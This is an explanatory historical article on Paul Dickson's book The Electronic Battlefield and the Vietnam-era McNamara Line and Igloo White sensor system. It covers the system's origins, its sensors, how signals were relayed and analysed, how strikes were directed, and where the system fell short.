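# Paul Dickson's account of Igloo White and the McNamara Line in The Electronic Battlefield

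## What is The Electronic Battlefield, and what problem does it describe?

*The Electronic Battlefield* (1976), by the journalist Paul Dickson, describes how the United States military came to use sensors and computers to find and attack its enemy during the Vietnam War. The title refers to a way of fighting in which remote sensors detect people or vehicles, computers locate them, and aircraft or artillery fire on the area, with few or no soldiers nearby. The best-known trial of the idea was Igloo White. American aircraft scattered microphones and vibration detectors in Laos along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies to South Vietnam. Igloo White was the surviving part of a larger barrier against infiltration, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced in 1967 and which soon became known as the McNamara Line.

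Indiana University Press published the book, which has 244 pages, including twelve of bibliography. The book covers more than the trail. A 1976 Kirkus review mentioned listening devices dropped from the air, infrared cameras, laser guidance, "bomblets" that were getting smaller and better, and pilotless aircraft, which the military had recently started calling "remotely piloted vehicles". Some of these aircraft had dropped propaganda leaflets on the enemy.

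### Dickson and his sources

Dickson was not a military specialist. According to the biographical note for the 2012 edition of *The Electronic Battlefield*, he served in the Navy after college, worked as a reporter for McGraw-Hill Publications and turned freelance in 1968. His first book, *Think Tanks* (1971), was about research institutes. It was useful preparation because the scientists who designed the sensor barrier in 1966 worked through one, the Institute for Defense Analyses. He next wrote about ice cream. He has since published more than 55 books, and his later work is mostly on baseball, the American language and twentieth-century history.

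Most of the official records on the sensor program were still secret when Dickson wrote the book. The Fund for Investigative Journalism gave him a grant to support his efforts to get certain Pentagon files declassified, but the grant is not evidence that those efforts succeeded.

Dickson did find people who would talk. John T. Correll, a former editor in chief of Air Force Magazine, quotes the book twice in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). In one quotation, a member of the barrier project describes an office so favored that it could have ordered 10,000 chocolate cream pies from the Army and received them by noon the next day. In the other, Dickson describes a tape that someone played for him. An Igloo White crew had recorded it at a North Vietnamese truck park in Laos. A single truck idles for several minutes, with artillery in the distance. A man shouts, engines start,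 and some drivers sound their horns. Then a jet comes in, there is a quick series of explosions, and the sound of the surviving trucks fades before anti-aircraft guns open fire.

This vivid passage shows the risk in this kind of source. Whoever chose the tape picked a few minutes in which the system worked, and a listener could not tell how many other strikes hit nothing. The Air Force played a different recording for a Senate committee, so it also used such tapes to present the program to outsiders. Dickson did report that some of the trucks drove off.

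The rest of what a reporter could use was public but scattered. A long, mocking 1972 article in the *Oregon Daily Emerald*, the University of Oregon's student newspaper, gives an idea of how much there was, drawing on trade magazines and on Senate debates and hearings. It may well be a reprint of a piece that Dickson and John Rothchild wrote for *The Washington Monthly* in 1971, but this is unconfirmed, so its claims are better treated as contemporary reporting than as Dickson's own. The article cited a February 1970 prediction in *Product Engineering* that Congress would finance another multi-billion-dollar program while learning almost nothing about its size or cost. In January 1970, more than 800 defense contractors had attended a briefing on the subject, and the organizers had turned away over twice as many for lack of room.

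Congress was slower to notice, partly because the Pentagon had given the program no budget line of its own and had split development and production among several dozen contractors, with none in overall charge. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin voiced the first public dissent in a speech in July 1970. According to the Oregon Daily Emerald, Proxmire had taken his facts from published trade, business and military magazines, but Senator Barry Goldwater of Arizona treated the speech as a breach of security and said the subject was "so highly classified" that even the Armed Services Committee had been unable to hold hearings on it. The committee held closed hearings that November, and reporters took much of what they later quoted from a published record of the testimony.

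Goldwater's complaint seems inconsistent with his own conduct. Nine months earlier, he had told the Senate that he had seen several of the new devices in operation, and had put into the public record the most ambitious description of the electronic battlefield that any senior officer had given.

### Westmoreland's forecast

That description was a speech by General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968 and was by then Chief of Staff of the Army. He gave it to the Association of the United States Army on October 14, 1969, and the Congressional Record (1969) printed the full text two days later. It is almost certainly the 1969 Westmoreland speech that Dickson reprinted as an appendix. Editors of very different politics published the speech, including the North American Congress on Latin America, a New Left research group, which ran it in November 1969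 as *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, presumably as a warning.

Westmoreland started from the Army's frequent failure to find the enemy in Vietnam, despite having plenty of firepower and, thanks to the helicopter, mobility. He told his audience that the Army was "not quite a giant without eyes", but that the comparison had some validity. Too many battles began when the enemy chose, and others never took place because enemy forces had slipped into the jungle, gone underground or crossed a border.

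Westmoreland then put this in historical context. At Waterloo, more than 140,000 troops fought on a front less than three miles long. As armies gained firepower and then mobility, they could spread out, and in Vietnam a single airmobile division covered hundreds of square miles. Throughout this period, their ability to locate the enemy had lagged behind. Westmoreland reasoned that if the Army could close that gap, it could reduce the number of men it needed much further.

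Westmoreland's argument centers on what soldiers call "fixing" an enemy, which means holding him in place long enough to destroy him. Armies had always used large numbers of troops for this. But a commander who always knows where the enemy is and can bring down massed fire at once has much less need to pin the enemy down with men on the ground. Fixing then becomes mainly a problem of time rather than space. Data links, "computer assisted intelligence evaluation" and automated fire control would locate and target the enemy almost instantly. Westmoreland wanted to replace "the man with the machine" wherever possible, and he thought that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield."

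The conclusion follows if surveillance is continuous and the first round is almost certain to kill, but these are demanding premises, and in 1969 both were forecasts. Westmoreland himself raised the obvious objection, that infantry was still bearing the brunt of the fighting in Vietnam. He replied that the tanks of 1917 and the helicopters of the 1950s had also looked unpromising compared with what came later. This reply is weak because it picks two machines that matured and leaves out those that did not. He was also less absolute than his most quotable lines suggest, since he still expected to need skilled individual soldiers, as well as mobile troops to block the enemy and drive him into a killing ground.

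The passage in the speech most important to Dickson's subject briefly explains where the sensors came from. The Pentagon's research director had asked scientists for devices to locate enemy forces on infiltration routes. After the devices passed their tests, the Army made plans in 1967 to use them "throughout the battlefield", and field experiments began in the middle of 1968. Within about two years, equipment designed to watch the routes into South Vietnam had become the basis of a general plan for land warfare. By the time of the speech, Westmoreland had appointed a brigadier general to coordinate the Army's work on the plan and was setting up a test center at Fort Hood, Texas.

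The Oregon Daily Emerald article reported that design work had begun on an intrusion-detection system for South Korea and that the US Border Patrol already had heat-sensing equipment for spotting people crossing the border. It also reported that a general had warned senators that vibration detectors would work badly in England because the chalk there is close to the surface. According to *Electronics* magazine, sensors tested in the war had been installed under the White House lawn and on the grounds of President Nixon's other homes, including Key Biscayne, where salt spray kept setting them off. The article also noted that the Defense Department was funding robot research at Stanford Research Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and suggested that the results would end up on the battlefield too.

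A political worry lay behind the interest in this hardware. In 1970, Proxmire asked how far the program would encourage the United States to enter more guerrilla wars. Kirkus Reviews put the point more strongly: remote control widens the range of hostilities that a president can undertake without risking American lives or asking Congress to declare war. The review doesn't make clear how much of this argument is Dickson's and how much is the reviewer's. Westmoreland had presented the same saving of American manpower as something the public would expect and applaud. Both sides thought the machines were meant to reduce the need for American troops, but they disagreed about whether this would lead to more wars.

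### Reviews and reissue

The Kirkus reviewer considered the Westmoreland speech the biggest nightmare in the book. The reviewer credited Dickson with concisely bringing together "some important and horrifying material", but called his treatment "no model of care or penetration" and ranked the book below *The Superwarriors* (1975), a broader survey by the military-affairs reporter James Canan. The review criticizes the quality of the analysis but does not identify any factual mistakes. The magazine *Worldview* also reviewed the book, in *The Electronic Battlefield by Paul Dickson* (1977).

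FoxAcre Press reissued Dickson's *The Electronic Battlefield* in June 2012, when American drone strikes were a subject of public argument. The publisher's synopsis opens with drones attacking "from half a world away" and presents the book as the story of how such warfare began. That description is partly fair, since the 1976 edition did deal with pilotless aircraft. But the synopsis was written 36 years later to sell the book, and its chronology is unreliable. Work on the sensor barrier began in 1966, when the American force in Vietnam was still growing, while the synopsis places the birth of the electronic battlefield in the "waning days" of the conflict. The work began because the American military had already failed to solve a problem by other means.

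### The trail and the bombing

The problem was that North Vietnam was moving men and weapons south through Laos, although Laos was officially neutral under an international agreement of 1962. Its borders were among those Westmoreland described as "politically beyond our reach." The United States was also fighting in Laos, mostly from the air, but no president publicly acknowledged American military involvement there until Nixon did in March 1970. An open invasion by American ground troops would have widened the war into another country, which the Johnson administration was anxious to avoid.

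When McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, about a barrier of some 160 miles across Vietnam and Laos, they replied that it would take six or seven Army divisions to clear and secure the ground and up to 48 months to finish. At roughly 15,000 men per division, that is about 100,000 soldiers. The Chiefs opposed the scheme and had no reason to understate what it required, but even a much smaller force would have been a heavy commitment of troops mainly to guard a line in the jungle.

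The trail also had many branches, so an army could not cut it at one point. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the North Vietnamese were adding a mile or two of new road a day even during the heaviest bombing. Trucks ran mainly in the dry season, from November to May. They traveled at night and under trees, so even pilots who were free to attack them had to find them first.

That left interdiction, the military term for attacking an enemy's supplies and reinforcements before they reach the fighting. Interdiction need not stop everything, and *The War against Trucks*, an Air Force history of the campaign in southern Laos, gives the purpose as "impeding the flow" of troops and supplies into South Vietnam. An air force can attack trucks one at a time on the road, as American aircraft had been doing in Laos since December 1964. It can also attack the depots, bridges and ports that the supplies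 pass through earlier.

Operation Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam that began in March 1965, was partly an attempt at the second. The administration also wanted the bombing to signal its determination to Hanoi without provoking the Soviet Union or China, so the White House selected the targets one by one and seldom approved strikes on major military targets around Hanoi and Haiphong, the country's main port. Supplies and troops kept moving south. Within six months McNamara was reconsidering the role of the air campaign, and by the spring of 1966 he had lost faith in it.

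People still disagree about why Rolling Thunder failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which sympathizes with the Air Force, suggests that the results might have been better if Washington had restricted the airmen less severely. McNamara thought the restrictions did not matter. He told a Senate committee in January 1967 that the bombing had not significantly reduced the flow of men and material to the South, and that no bombing he could contemplate would do so. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because McNamara's claim depends heavily on which campaigns he was willing to contemplate. He regarded the war as an insurgency in the South and did not want to overthrow the government in Hanoi, which ruled out the kind of campaign the Air Force wanted to try. Rolling Thunder's failure therefore could not show whether an unrestricted campaign would have worked.

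McNamara would not bomb the North harder, and the Joint Chiefs had told him what it would take to hold a line with troops. So in 1966 he wanted a way to stop men and trucks on the route south without doing either.

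## How did a fence across Vietnam become a sensor network in Laos?

The idea McNamara took up had reached the Pentagon in January 1966, in a memo from Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who consulted there part-time. According to *The Air War in North Vietnam*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, Fisher wanted to give the administration another way to stop infiltration so that it could stop bombing the North. He sent the memo to John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, who passed a lightly edited version to McNamara six weeks later.

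McNaughton's version proposed minefields, barbed wire, walls, ditches and strongpoints near the 17th parallel, where North and South Vietnam met. The barrier would run from the sea to the Mekong River, about 160 miles in a straight line, but only "to the extent necessary". Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the 160-mile figure to Fisher, perhaps correctly, but the Pentagon Papers quote it from McNaughton's text. They describe Fisher's own idea as a line of wire, mines and chemicals dropped mainly from the air. Fisher expected construction on the ground to be difficult and to meet fierce opposition. Both the wall and the air-dropped barrier were therefore under discussion before any scientist studied the question.

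Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, replied on April 7 that the barrier would take seven or eight divisions and up to four years. The Joint Chiefs' estimate was six or seven divisions and four years. The Pentagon Papers volume calls Sharp's list of problems "exaggerated", but a precedent supported him. Brush (1996), in *The Story Behind the McNamara Line*, likens Fisher's proposal to the Morice Line, the electrified fence that France built along Algeria's borders in 1957. That line cut infiltration by as much as 90 percent, but it ran through much more open country than Vietnam's, and the French used 80,000 combat troops to man it.

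### The Jason study

That spring, four scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered to spend the summer working on technical problems of the war. McNamara accepted, and on April 26 he told McNaughton that the group should examine, among other things, a "fence" across the infiltration trails. Because the scientists studied a barrier at McNamara's request, he could not fairly treat their later support for it as independent confirmation.

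The scientists worked through the Jason division of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which recruited academics for short studies. Writers give different numbers for the group because they count different things. The Pentagon Papers put the whole summer study at 67 people, 20 of them from the institute's own staff, which leaves 47 outside scientists. The barrier report has only 15 names on its title page, including the physicist Murray Gell-Mann.

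The group concluded that, as of July 1966, the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. North Vietnam made few weapons and mainly passed on Soviet and Chinese ones. Moving them took only a small fraction of its transport network. Intelligence analysts estimated the bomb damage at about $86 million, while Soviet and Chinese aid in 1965 alone was between $250 million and $400 million.

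The scientists accepted that political restrictions had weakened the bombing, but they doubted that lifting some of those restrictions or mining Haiphong would make much difference. George Carver of the CIA commented that October on McNamara's similar conclusions. He agreed about the bombing's results so far, but thought that closing Haiphong and continuously cutting the railways to China could have a significant impact.

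In *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier*, Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues (1966) largely gave up on a fence. A parallel group had studied a physical fence along the border, and its work suggested that the terrain was too extreme, the enemy too good at ambushes and the likely American casualties too high. The Jason scientists kept a manned "fence" only as a possible link between the eastern end of their barrier and the sea.

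They proposed two zones, each about 100 kilometers long:

- **Against people:** a zone 20 kilometers deep along the southern edge of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the buffer strip between the two Vietnams, and on into Laos. Aircraft would keep it sown with Gravel, a small mine that wounded feet and legs, and microphones would pick up the explosions. Aspirin-sized "button bomblets", too weak to hurt anyone wearing shoes, might add more noise.
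- **Against trucks:** a zone 40 kilometers deep in Laos, with a microphone every mile or so along each usable road.

Patrol planes would monitor both zones day and night and direct other aircraft to drop cluster bombs on whatever the microphones picked up. At this stage the barrier was mainly a minefield with some sensors in it. Every month it would need about 20 million Gravel mines and 10,000 cluster bombs, but only 1,600 microphones. The mines and bombs made up most of the estimated cost of $800 million a year, which excluded aircraft and factories.

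Deitchman and colleagues thought the barrier could be largely working within about a year, but that the North Vietnamese might find countermeasures within months by sweeping mines, building shelters, fooling the sensors and bringing in more anti-aircraft guns. They expected a long "battle of the barrier" in which each side kept adapting. They also warned that even a completely successful barrier would have no visible effect for some time, because supplies were already on the way and estimates of the traffic were poor. The Jason report on the bombing had criticized officials for failing to connect bomb damage with the war in the South, and the barrier was open to much the same criticism.

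The scientists recommended that a task force design and test the system, then help the armed forces install it only if the barrier still looked promising after a few months.

### Starbird's task force

The scientists briefed McNamara on August 30. Sharp called the barrier "impracticable" on September 13, and two days later McNamara appointed Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird, an Army research and engineering officer, to build it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Starbird had until September 15, 1967, to get the first parts working, a deadline that later slipped to November 1. His task force took the deliberately dull cover name Defense Communications Planning Group (DCPG).

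In an October memo, McNamara told President Johnson that the barrier would cost about $1 billion and occupy 10,000 to 20,000 troops, a fraction of what Sharp had said it would need. A draft memo in November put the cost at $1 billion a year. The October figure had no time period, so the two may be the same estimate. McNamara also wanted the barrier to help start negotiations. He recommended that Johnson stop increasing the bombing and consider halting it in all or part of the North, and he thought a barrier would show that America's only aim was to protect the South.

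This link to the bombing helps explain the military's hostility. In October, the Joint Chiefs endorsed the barrier in principle, though they worried about the resources it would take. In November, sensing that Pentagon analysts were building a case for it at the expense of the bombing, they wrote that its effectiveness was "open to serious question".

General Westmoreland's position is less clear, but he seems to have been an opponent who reluctantly came to accept the barrier. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists him among the opponents, but Brush notes that he had suggested a barrier of his own in 1964, with an international force protecting engineers as they built a road across Laos to Thailand. He distrusted a barrier without soldiers, and argued in his memoir that no fence would be foolproof "without men to cover it by fire", which could tie down a battalion every mile or so. After talking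 to him in October 1966, McNaughton reported that Westmoreland seemed to be "fighting the barrier less", although he still feared that its main purpose was to justify an end to the bombing.

In January 1967, the White House gave the project the "highest national priority". The LBJ Presidential Library's *NSAM # 359* (1967) records a separate order of January 26 giving the same status to Gravel, two types of cluster bomb and another small mine called Dragontooth. These orders suggest that the task force could get priority for almost anything, and that the boast about chocolate cream pies that Dickson collected from someone on the project was not much of an exaggeration.

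The project had money and high priority, but some of the ideas considered for it were impractical. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, without giving a source, that planners considered training pigeons to carry explosives onto trucks and disguising sensors as dog droppings. They dropped the pigeon idea partly because the birds could not distinguish communist trucks from others, and the disguise because there were no dogs on the trail.

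### The line below the DMZ

While Starbird's group developed the air-dropped system, Westmoreland's headquarters turned the optional "fence" into a major construction project. Brush describes a cleared strip 600 to 1,000 meters wide, with barbed wire, mines, sensors and watchtowers. Behind it would be manned strongpoints, then artillery bases. This solid line would run about 30 kilometers inland from the coast. In the mountains farther west, minefields and barbed wire would block only the likeliest routes. Hilltop bases would provide artillery fire and send out troops to hunt infiltrators. The first phase was due in November 1967 and the second in July 1968.

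The Marines, who were responsible for that part of South Vietnam, began building the barrier in the summer of 1967. Their commanders disliked the idea because they wanted their men for mobile operations, and the barrier took troops and supplies they could not easily spare. Construction crews also worked within range of North Vietnamese guns. One Marine officer said that against this enemy "you'd have to build the zone all the way to India", and that even then the North Vietnamese would probably burrow under it. Westmoreland, who had made much the same point about manpower, complained that the Marines were giving the work too little attention and managing it badly.

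McNamara announced at a press conference on September 7, 1967, that a plan was under way for an electronic barrier south of the DMZ, although the project was by then nearly a year old and parts of it were almost complete. The half in Laos stayed officially secret, largely because the Thai and Laotian governments were sensitive about operations on their territory. But the *Bangkok World*, an English-language newspaper, soon ran a front-page story about sensors along the trail.

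The announcement also led the DCPG to give the two halves separate code names. The dates below come from Gatlin's *Igloo White (Initial Phase)* (1968), a classified Air Force history finished within two months of the last change.

| From | Code name | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 1966 | Practice Nine | The whole barrier |
| June 14, 1967 | Illinois City | The whole barrier |
| July 15, 1967 | Dye Marker | The whole barrier, then only the ground line from September 8 |
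| September 8, 1967 | Muscle Shoals | The air-supported system in Laos and the western edge of South Vietnam |
| June 1968 | Igloo White | The new name for Muscle Shoals |

Muscle Shoals had two parts, Mud River against vehicles and Dump Truck against people. Later accounts simplify the history of the names. Shields (1971), in *Igloo White, January 1970-September 1971*, lists Practice Nine, Muscle Shoals and Igloo White in sequence, which fits the Laos system but omits two names. Air & Space Forces Magazine uses Muscle Shoals for the Laos segment and Igloo White for its technology. According to Gatlin's dates, Muscle Shoals and Igloo White were successive names for the same system.

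McNamara had wanted an alternative to more bombing, but the Air Force had meanwhile settled on a more modest purpose for the Laos half. Seventh Air Force, which would run it, wrote in August 1967 that the system would "augment the current overall interdiction program, not substitute for it". The command treated the sensors mainly as a source of intelligence, which gave it a new way to find targets.

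### Khe Sanh and the cancellation

The truck sensors in Laos began operating on December 1, 1967, a month late. The system against people followed on January 20, 1968, and the next day the Air Force extended it to Khe Sanh, where North Vietnamese troops were besieging a Marine base in the northwestern corner of South Vietnam. Westmoreland made the base his top priority and sent it the sensors and related equipment intended for the line along the DMZ.

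During January, aircraft dropped 316 sensors in the Dump Truck area, 171 to detect ground vibration and 145 to detect sound. At the end of the month, 210 were still working, in 44 strings (rows laid along likely routes). Gatlin's totals cover the whole Dump Truck area, including Khe Sanh, so the number around the base was probably smaller.

The Marines had opposed the barrier, but they liked the sensors and fired artillery at suspected targets whenever they had enough ammunition. Colonel David Lownds, who commanded the base at Khe Sanh, thought his casualties "would have almost doubled" without the sensors. Kenneth Case, a Jason physicist, went further and said the sensors were how the Marines got out of Khe Sanh. Lownds's opinion deserves more weight because he had no stake in the invention, but he was still guessing what would have happened without the sensors. Their effect is also hard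 to separate from that of the bombing and shelling that followed their signals.

None of this helped the case for a line of sensors. As Brush points out, the defenders of Khe Sanh were almost surrounded, so the battle showed that sensors could protect a base from every direction, but not that a line of them could close a border. Commanders elsewhere in South Vietnam now wanted sensors for their own operations, which increased competition for the equipment.

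McNamara left office on February 29, 1968. The siege ended in April, but work on the barrier did not resume. That spring, a captain who had taken part in several operations near the DMZ told a reporter that he had read about the barbed wire and electronic devices there, "but it just is not there." Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defense secretary, publicly canceled the barrier in March 1969, saying, "It did not work out as expected."

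That left Igloo White. Fisher had proposed a barrier so that the United States could stop bombing North Vietnam, and Johnson stopped the bombing in 1968. The Air Force then concentrated its bombing on the trail in Laos and used Igloo White's sensors to find the trucks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force had been the service most opposed to McNamara's idea.

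## How did a sensor signal become an air strike?

When a truck drove south through Laos at night in late 1969, the first American device to detect it was probably an ADSID (Air-Delivered Seismic Intrusion Detector), a spike stuck in the ground near the road that responded to vibration. The ADSID transmitted only a brief radio signal with its own identity code, without pictures or sound. People and machines in several other places had to turn that code into a location and a time before aircraft could bomb the truck.

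### The sensors

Air & Space Forces Magazine gives these details for the main early sensors:

| Sensor | What it detected | Length and weight | Where it ended up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADSID | Ground vibration | 31 inches, 25 pounds | In the soil |
| Acoubuoy | Sound | 36 inches, 26 pounds | Hanging in a tree by its parachute |
| Spikebuoy | Sound | 66 inches, 40 pounds | In the soil, with the antenna showing |

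Engineers had adapted both listening devices from the buoys the Navy dropped into the sea to detect submarines. The devices picked up sounds from every direction and from as far as a kilometer away, according to *The War against Trucks*, so an analyst who did not know the local roads might not be able to place a noise. *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, a chapter of an Air Force history covering 1970 and 1971, puts the acoustic range at about three times the seismic range, which would give the seismic ADSID a range of roughly 300 meters.

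A single sensor could show that something was nearby, but not where it was going. Aircraft therefore dropped sensors in strings, usually three to six along a road. The order in which they went off gave the direction of travel, and the time between signals gave the speed.

Navy patrol planes and Air Force helicopters dropped the sensors at first, but ground fire made this too dangerous, and F-4 jets began to take over in March 1968. According to Caine's *Igloo White, July 1968* (1970), the F-4 had to fly straight and level at 550 knots, no more than 2,000 feet above the ground, while a camera photographed the terrain at each release. Technicians used the photographs to work out where each sensor had landed to within about 40 to 60 meters. The American ambassador in Vientiane had to approve every string of sensors in Laos.

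The sensors' batteries usually lasted a few weeks. Most of the "Long Life" ADSIDs that aircraft dropped in southern North Vietnam around the bombing halt of November 1968 failed in less than a month. Sensors that lasted too long were also a nuisance, because each one occupied a radio address.

The early sensors broadcast on 31 channels with 27 tone codes each, allowing at most 837 distinct addresses (31 × 27). Caine notes that the number of active sensors never reached that limit. From October 1968, the Air Force added sensors that operators could control by radio. An operator could set one to report at once, to count activations and send the total later, or to transmit sound. By February 1971, a third generation with 32 channels and 64 codes on each, or 2,048 addresses, had replaced all the earlier models.

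These limits cast doubt on the network of "some 20,000" sensors described in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Caine gives a theoretical maximum of 20,480 for the third generation, but adds that the computers could handle only slightly more than 2,000. The magazine's figure makes more sense as a total for the whole program, since aircraft dropped almost 3,400 sensors between April and September 1968 alone.

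### Relay and analysis

The signals were too weak to reach Thailand, so an aircraft had to circle within range and pass them on. For most of the program, that aircraft was the EC-121R, a converted airliner with a crew of 15 to 22. From 16,000 to 18,000 feet, it could pick up signals from sensors within 43 nautical miles (about 80 kilometers) with roughly 90 percent accuracy. If the link to the ground failed, its own crew could read the signals.

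The EC-121Rs were old and put many lives at risk, so the Air Force tried replacing them with a small single-engine Beechcraft that could fly by remote control, though in practice a pilot was always aboard. *The War against Trucks* quotes a navigator who described the typical pilot setting out with "his blanket, a gallon of coffee, and War and Peace". The Beechcraft's engines kept failing. Air & Space Forces Magazine writes that the Beechcraft took over at the end of 1970, but *The War against Trucks* reports that the last EC-121Rs left Thailand a year later and that modified C-130 transports replaced them.

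The relay aircraft sent the signals to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in eastern Thailand. About 400 Air Force people worked there in a unit called Task Force Alpha. In the early months, 40 to 60 percent of the data was lost to radio interference, faulty equipment on the aircraft and overloading at the center. By early 1969 the loss had fallen to about 17 percent.

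The center had two IBM 360/65 computers, which stored maps of the trail and the position of every sensor. Codes from the seismic sensors went straight into the computers, but sound went first to specialists, who listened to it, analyzed its frequencies and typed in what they thought it was. Every five minutes the system printed a sheet showing how often each sensor had gone off in each of the previous 40 minutes, on a scale up to six. Where a specialist had identified the sound, a letter replaced the number: T for truck, A for aircraft or V for voices. A screen showed the same information and updated every minute.

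An analyst then had to interpret the pattern. A truck passing a string of sensors normally left a diagonal run of numbers on the sheet as the sensors went off in turn. The analyst also had to know the road and the quirks of individual sensors. A Seventh Air Force study in November 1969 found that the analysts' truck counts were very close to what pilots saw, though they tended to overcount large convoys slightly. The Air Force was evaluating its own system, but the result suggests that analysts could count trucks reasonably well when a string was working.

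### Predicting where the truck would be

The center had to predict where a truck would be when the aircraft arrived, because a bomb aimed at the sensor that had just detected the truck would land behind it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two sensors are 300 meters apart, and a convoy sets off the second one 60 seconds after the first. The convoy's speed is 300 ÷ 60 = 5 meters per second, or about 11 miles an hour. At that speed, it will reach a point 3 kilometers ahead in 3,000 ÷ 5 = 600 seconds, so the center calls for bombs to hit that point in 10 minutes. If the road gets worse and the convoy slows to 4 meters per second, it covers only 2,400 meters in that time, and the bombs fall 600 meters in front of it.

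Errors in the sensor positions add to the problem. If each of the two sensors is 50 meters from its plotted position, the real gap could be from 200 to 400 meters, and the real speed from 3.3 to 6.7 meters per second. In a string of ten sensors spanning 2,700 meters, the same errors at the two ends would change the estimated speed by less than 4 percent. This is probably one reason the Air Force used strings of 8 to 12 sensors in the zones where it planned to bomb moving trucks.

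The example also helps explain why Brigadier General William Evans, the Air Force's special assistant for sensors, said at a Pentagon briefing in February 1971, "We are not bombing a precise point on the ground." The sensors picked up sound, not images, so aircraft used weapons that covered the whole zone where the trucks should be. According to Caine, these were generally cluster bombs, which scattered bomblets over an area about 3,000 feet long and 2,200 feet wide. If that pattern was centered on the predicted point, it reached about 450 meters in each direction along the road, not far enough to hit the convoy in the example.

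Weapons that covered a whole zone also did less damage to each truck. *The War against Trucks* notes that the bomblets' fragments were too light to do much damage except to radiators, tires and gasoline tanks. The 500-pound bombs that Navy and Marine aircraft used could demolish a truck, but only with a nearly direct hit.

### Two routes to a strike

The analyst usually reported a promising target to an airborne command post, a C-130 transport whose controllers decided whether to send aircraft. A forward air controller, a pilot who found and marked targets for others, might then look for the trucks, or a gunship might go after them. Less urgent information, such as the likely position of a truck park, went to Seventh Air Force headquarters near Saigon, which planned later strikes.

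This route could be slow. In a May 1970 test in the far south of Laos, the command post received the center's report an average of 13 minutes after the last truck in a five-truck convoy had passed the sensors. At 5 meters per second, a truck would have gone almost 4 kilometers by then. An EC-121R crew with a plotting machine on board could alert a gunship before the last truck had passed all the sensors in the string.

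Caine reports that live sensor information helped locate only slightly more than 20 percent of the targets attacked in the first Commando Hunt campaign, the bombing of the trail from November 1968 to April 1969. For most of that campaign, Task Force Alpha directed some of the aircraft itself. The Air Force then returned the job to the airborne command posts, after finding that the people reading the sensors and the people directing the aircraft did not need to be in the same place.

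In November 1969, it made an exception called Commando Bolt. A three-man team at Nakhon Phanom ran these strikes from a balcony above the control room:

1. An intelligence officer watched a screen for signals from specially planted strings. If a signal looked real, he and a fighter pilot beside him compared it with other sensors or asked a specialist to listen in.
2. They switched to a map on which a "worm" crawled down the road at the trucks' calculated speed. The computer kept updating the arrival times at several points chosen in advance.
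3. The pilot on the team picked a point and radioed the time to waiting aircraft. An enlisted technician kept the log and told the airborne command post.
4. An F-4 crew entered the data into a small onboard computer, which worked out the course, altitude and speed. The aircraft found its position with loran, a navigation system based on the timing of radio signals. Navy and Marine A-6s could also pick up the moving trucks on radar.
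5. If the trucks changed speed, the team told the crew to drop long or short.

Commando Bolt removed a step from the chain, but it still needed trucks and aircraft to be in the right place at the same time. On some nights there were trucks but no aircraft, and on others aircraft circled with nothing to attack. By mid-January 1970, crews had also been unable to see the results of 64 percent of the fast jets' strikes, mainly because of the weather.

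### How much was automatic?

The historian Paul Edwards describes a much more automatic system in his book about computers in Cold War America, excerpted on Constant's *The Closed World* page. In his account, the center radioed coordinates to F-4s as soon as its computers had worked out the worm's speed and direction. The aircraft's own computers then guided them to a square on the map. The center's computers could also release the bombs, so the pilot might only "sit and watch" as the jungle exploded. The process normally took no more than five minutes.

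Edwards's description partly matches the Air Force records, which include both the worm and the onboard navigation computer. He is probably also right that in many attacks no American saw the target, given how many results went unobserved. But his description fits Commando Bolt much better than the usual process, in which a pilot or gunship crew often had to find the trucks.

The claim about bomb release is more doubtful. In the procedure that Caine and *The War against Trucks* describe, a man radioed the instructions and the crew flew the attack. Caine says some jets could drop their bombs on a signal from the A-6 leading them, which is the closest his account comes to remote release. *Reflections of a Technocrat* (McLucas, Alnwick and Benson, 2006) also places the strike aircraft under airborne command posts. McLucas had headed MITRE, which provided technical support for the center, and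 had little reason to play down the center's automation. Remote release may have been technically possible, but these accounts do not show it in use.

Five minutes also seems to have been faster than usual. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the same figure, but only for how soon aircraft "might" arrive if circumstances warranted.

Machines relayed the signals, counted them and did the arithmetic, while people decided where to plant the strings of sensors, whether a signal was a truck, whether to attack it and with which aircraft. People had a lot of room for judgment, but they often had to rely on numbers and sounds from a place they couldn't see.

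### What went wrong

The sensors reacted to many things besides trucks. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists wind, thunder, rain, earth tremors and animals, "especially frogs". In 1970, when a Senate investigator asked about false alarms, Major Jerry Hudson replied that the military had dropped the term. According to the Oregon Daily Emerald, the new term was "non-targetable activation".

American forces caused some of the system's problems. Bombing and shelling set off the sensors around Khe Sanh so often that analysts could not log all the signals. In early 1971, investigators examined 29 cases of radio interference and found a strong correlation with B-52s and their escorts jamming enemy radar. Planners had known since 1966 that the link from the sensors to the aircraft was easy to jam and had accepted the risk to save time, but the North Vietnamese apparently never tried to jam it.

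The part of the system meant to detect people on foot barely got started. The Air Force suspended it when the sensors were needed at Khe Sanh. Caine writes that by July 1968 the small mines it relied on had "proved to be relatively ineffective", but doesn't say why. Aircraft later scattered mines around working sensors to prevent tampering. American intelligence believed that soldiers walked south on paths separate from the truck roads, so strings of sensors along the roads would have missed many of them.

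Sensor strings also covered few of the roads. In April 1971, Seventh Air Force reported that they covered only 3.5 percent of the routes in Laos that vehicles could use. This was less of a problem than it sounds, because a string on one short stretch could count the traffic on a long road. But a string missed drivers who took another route, and the North Vietnamese kept building roads. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Americans did not know about some entire routes, and that in 1972 North Vietnamese tanks reached South Vietnam without being detected on the trail.

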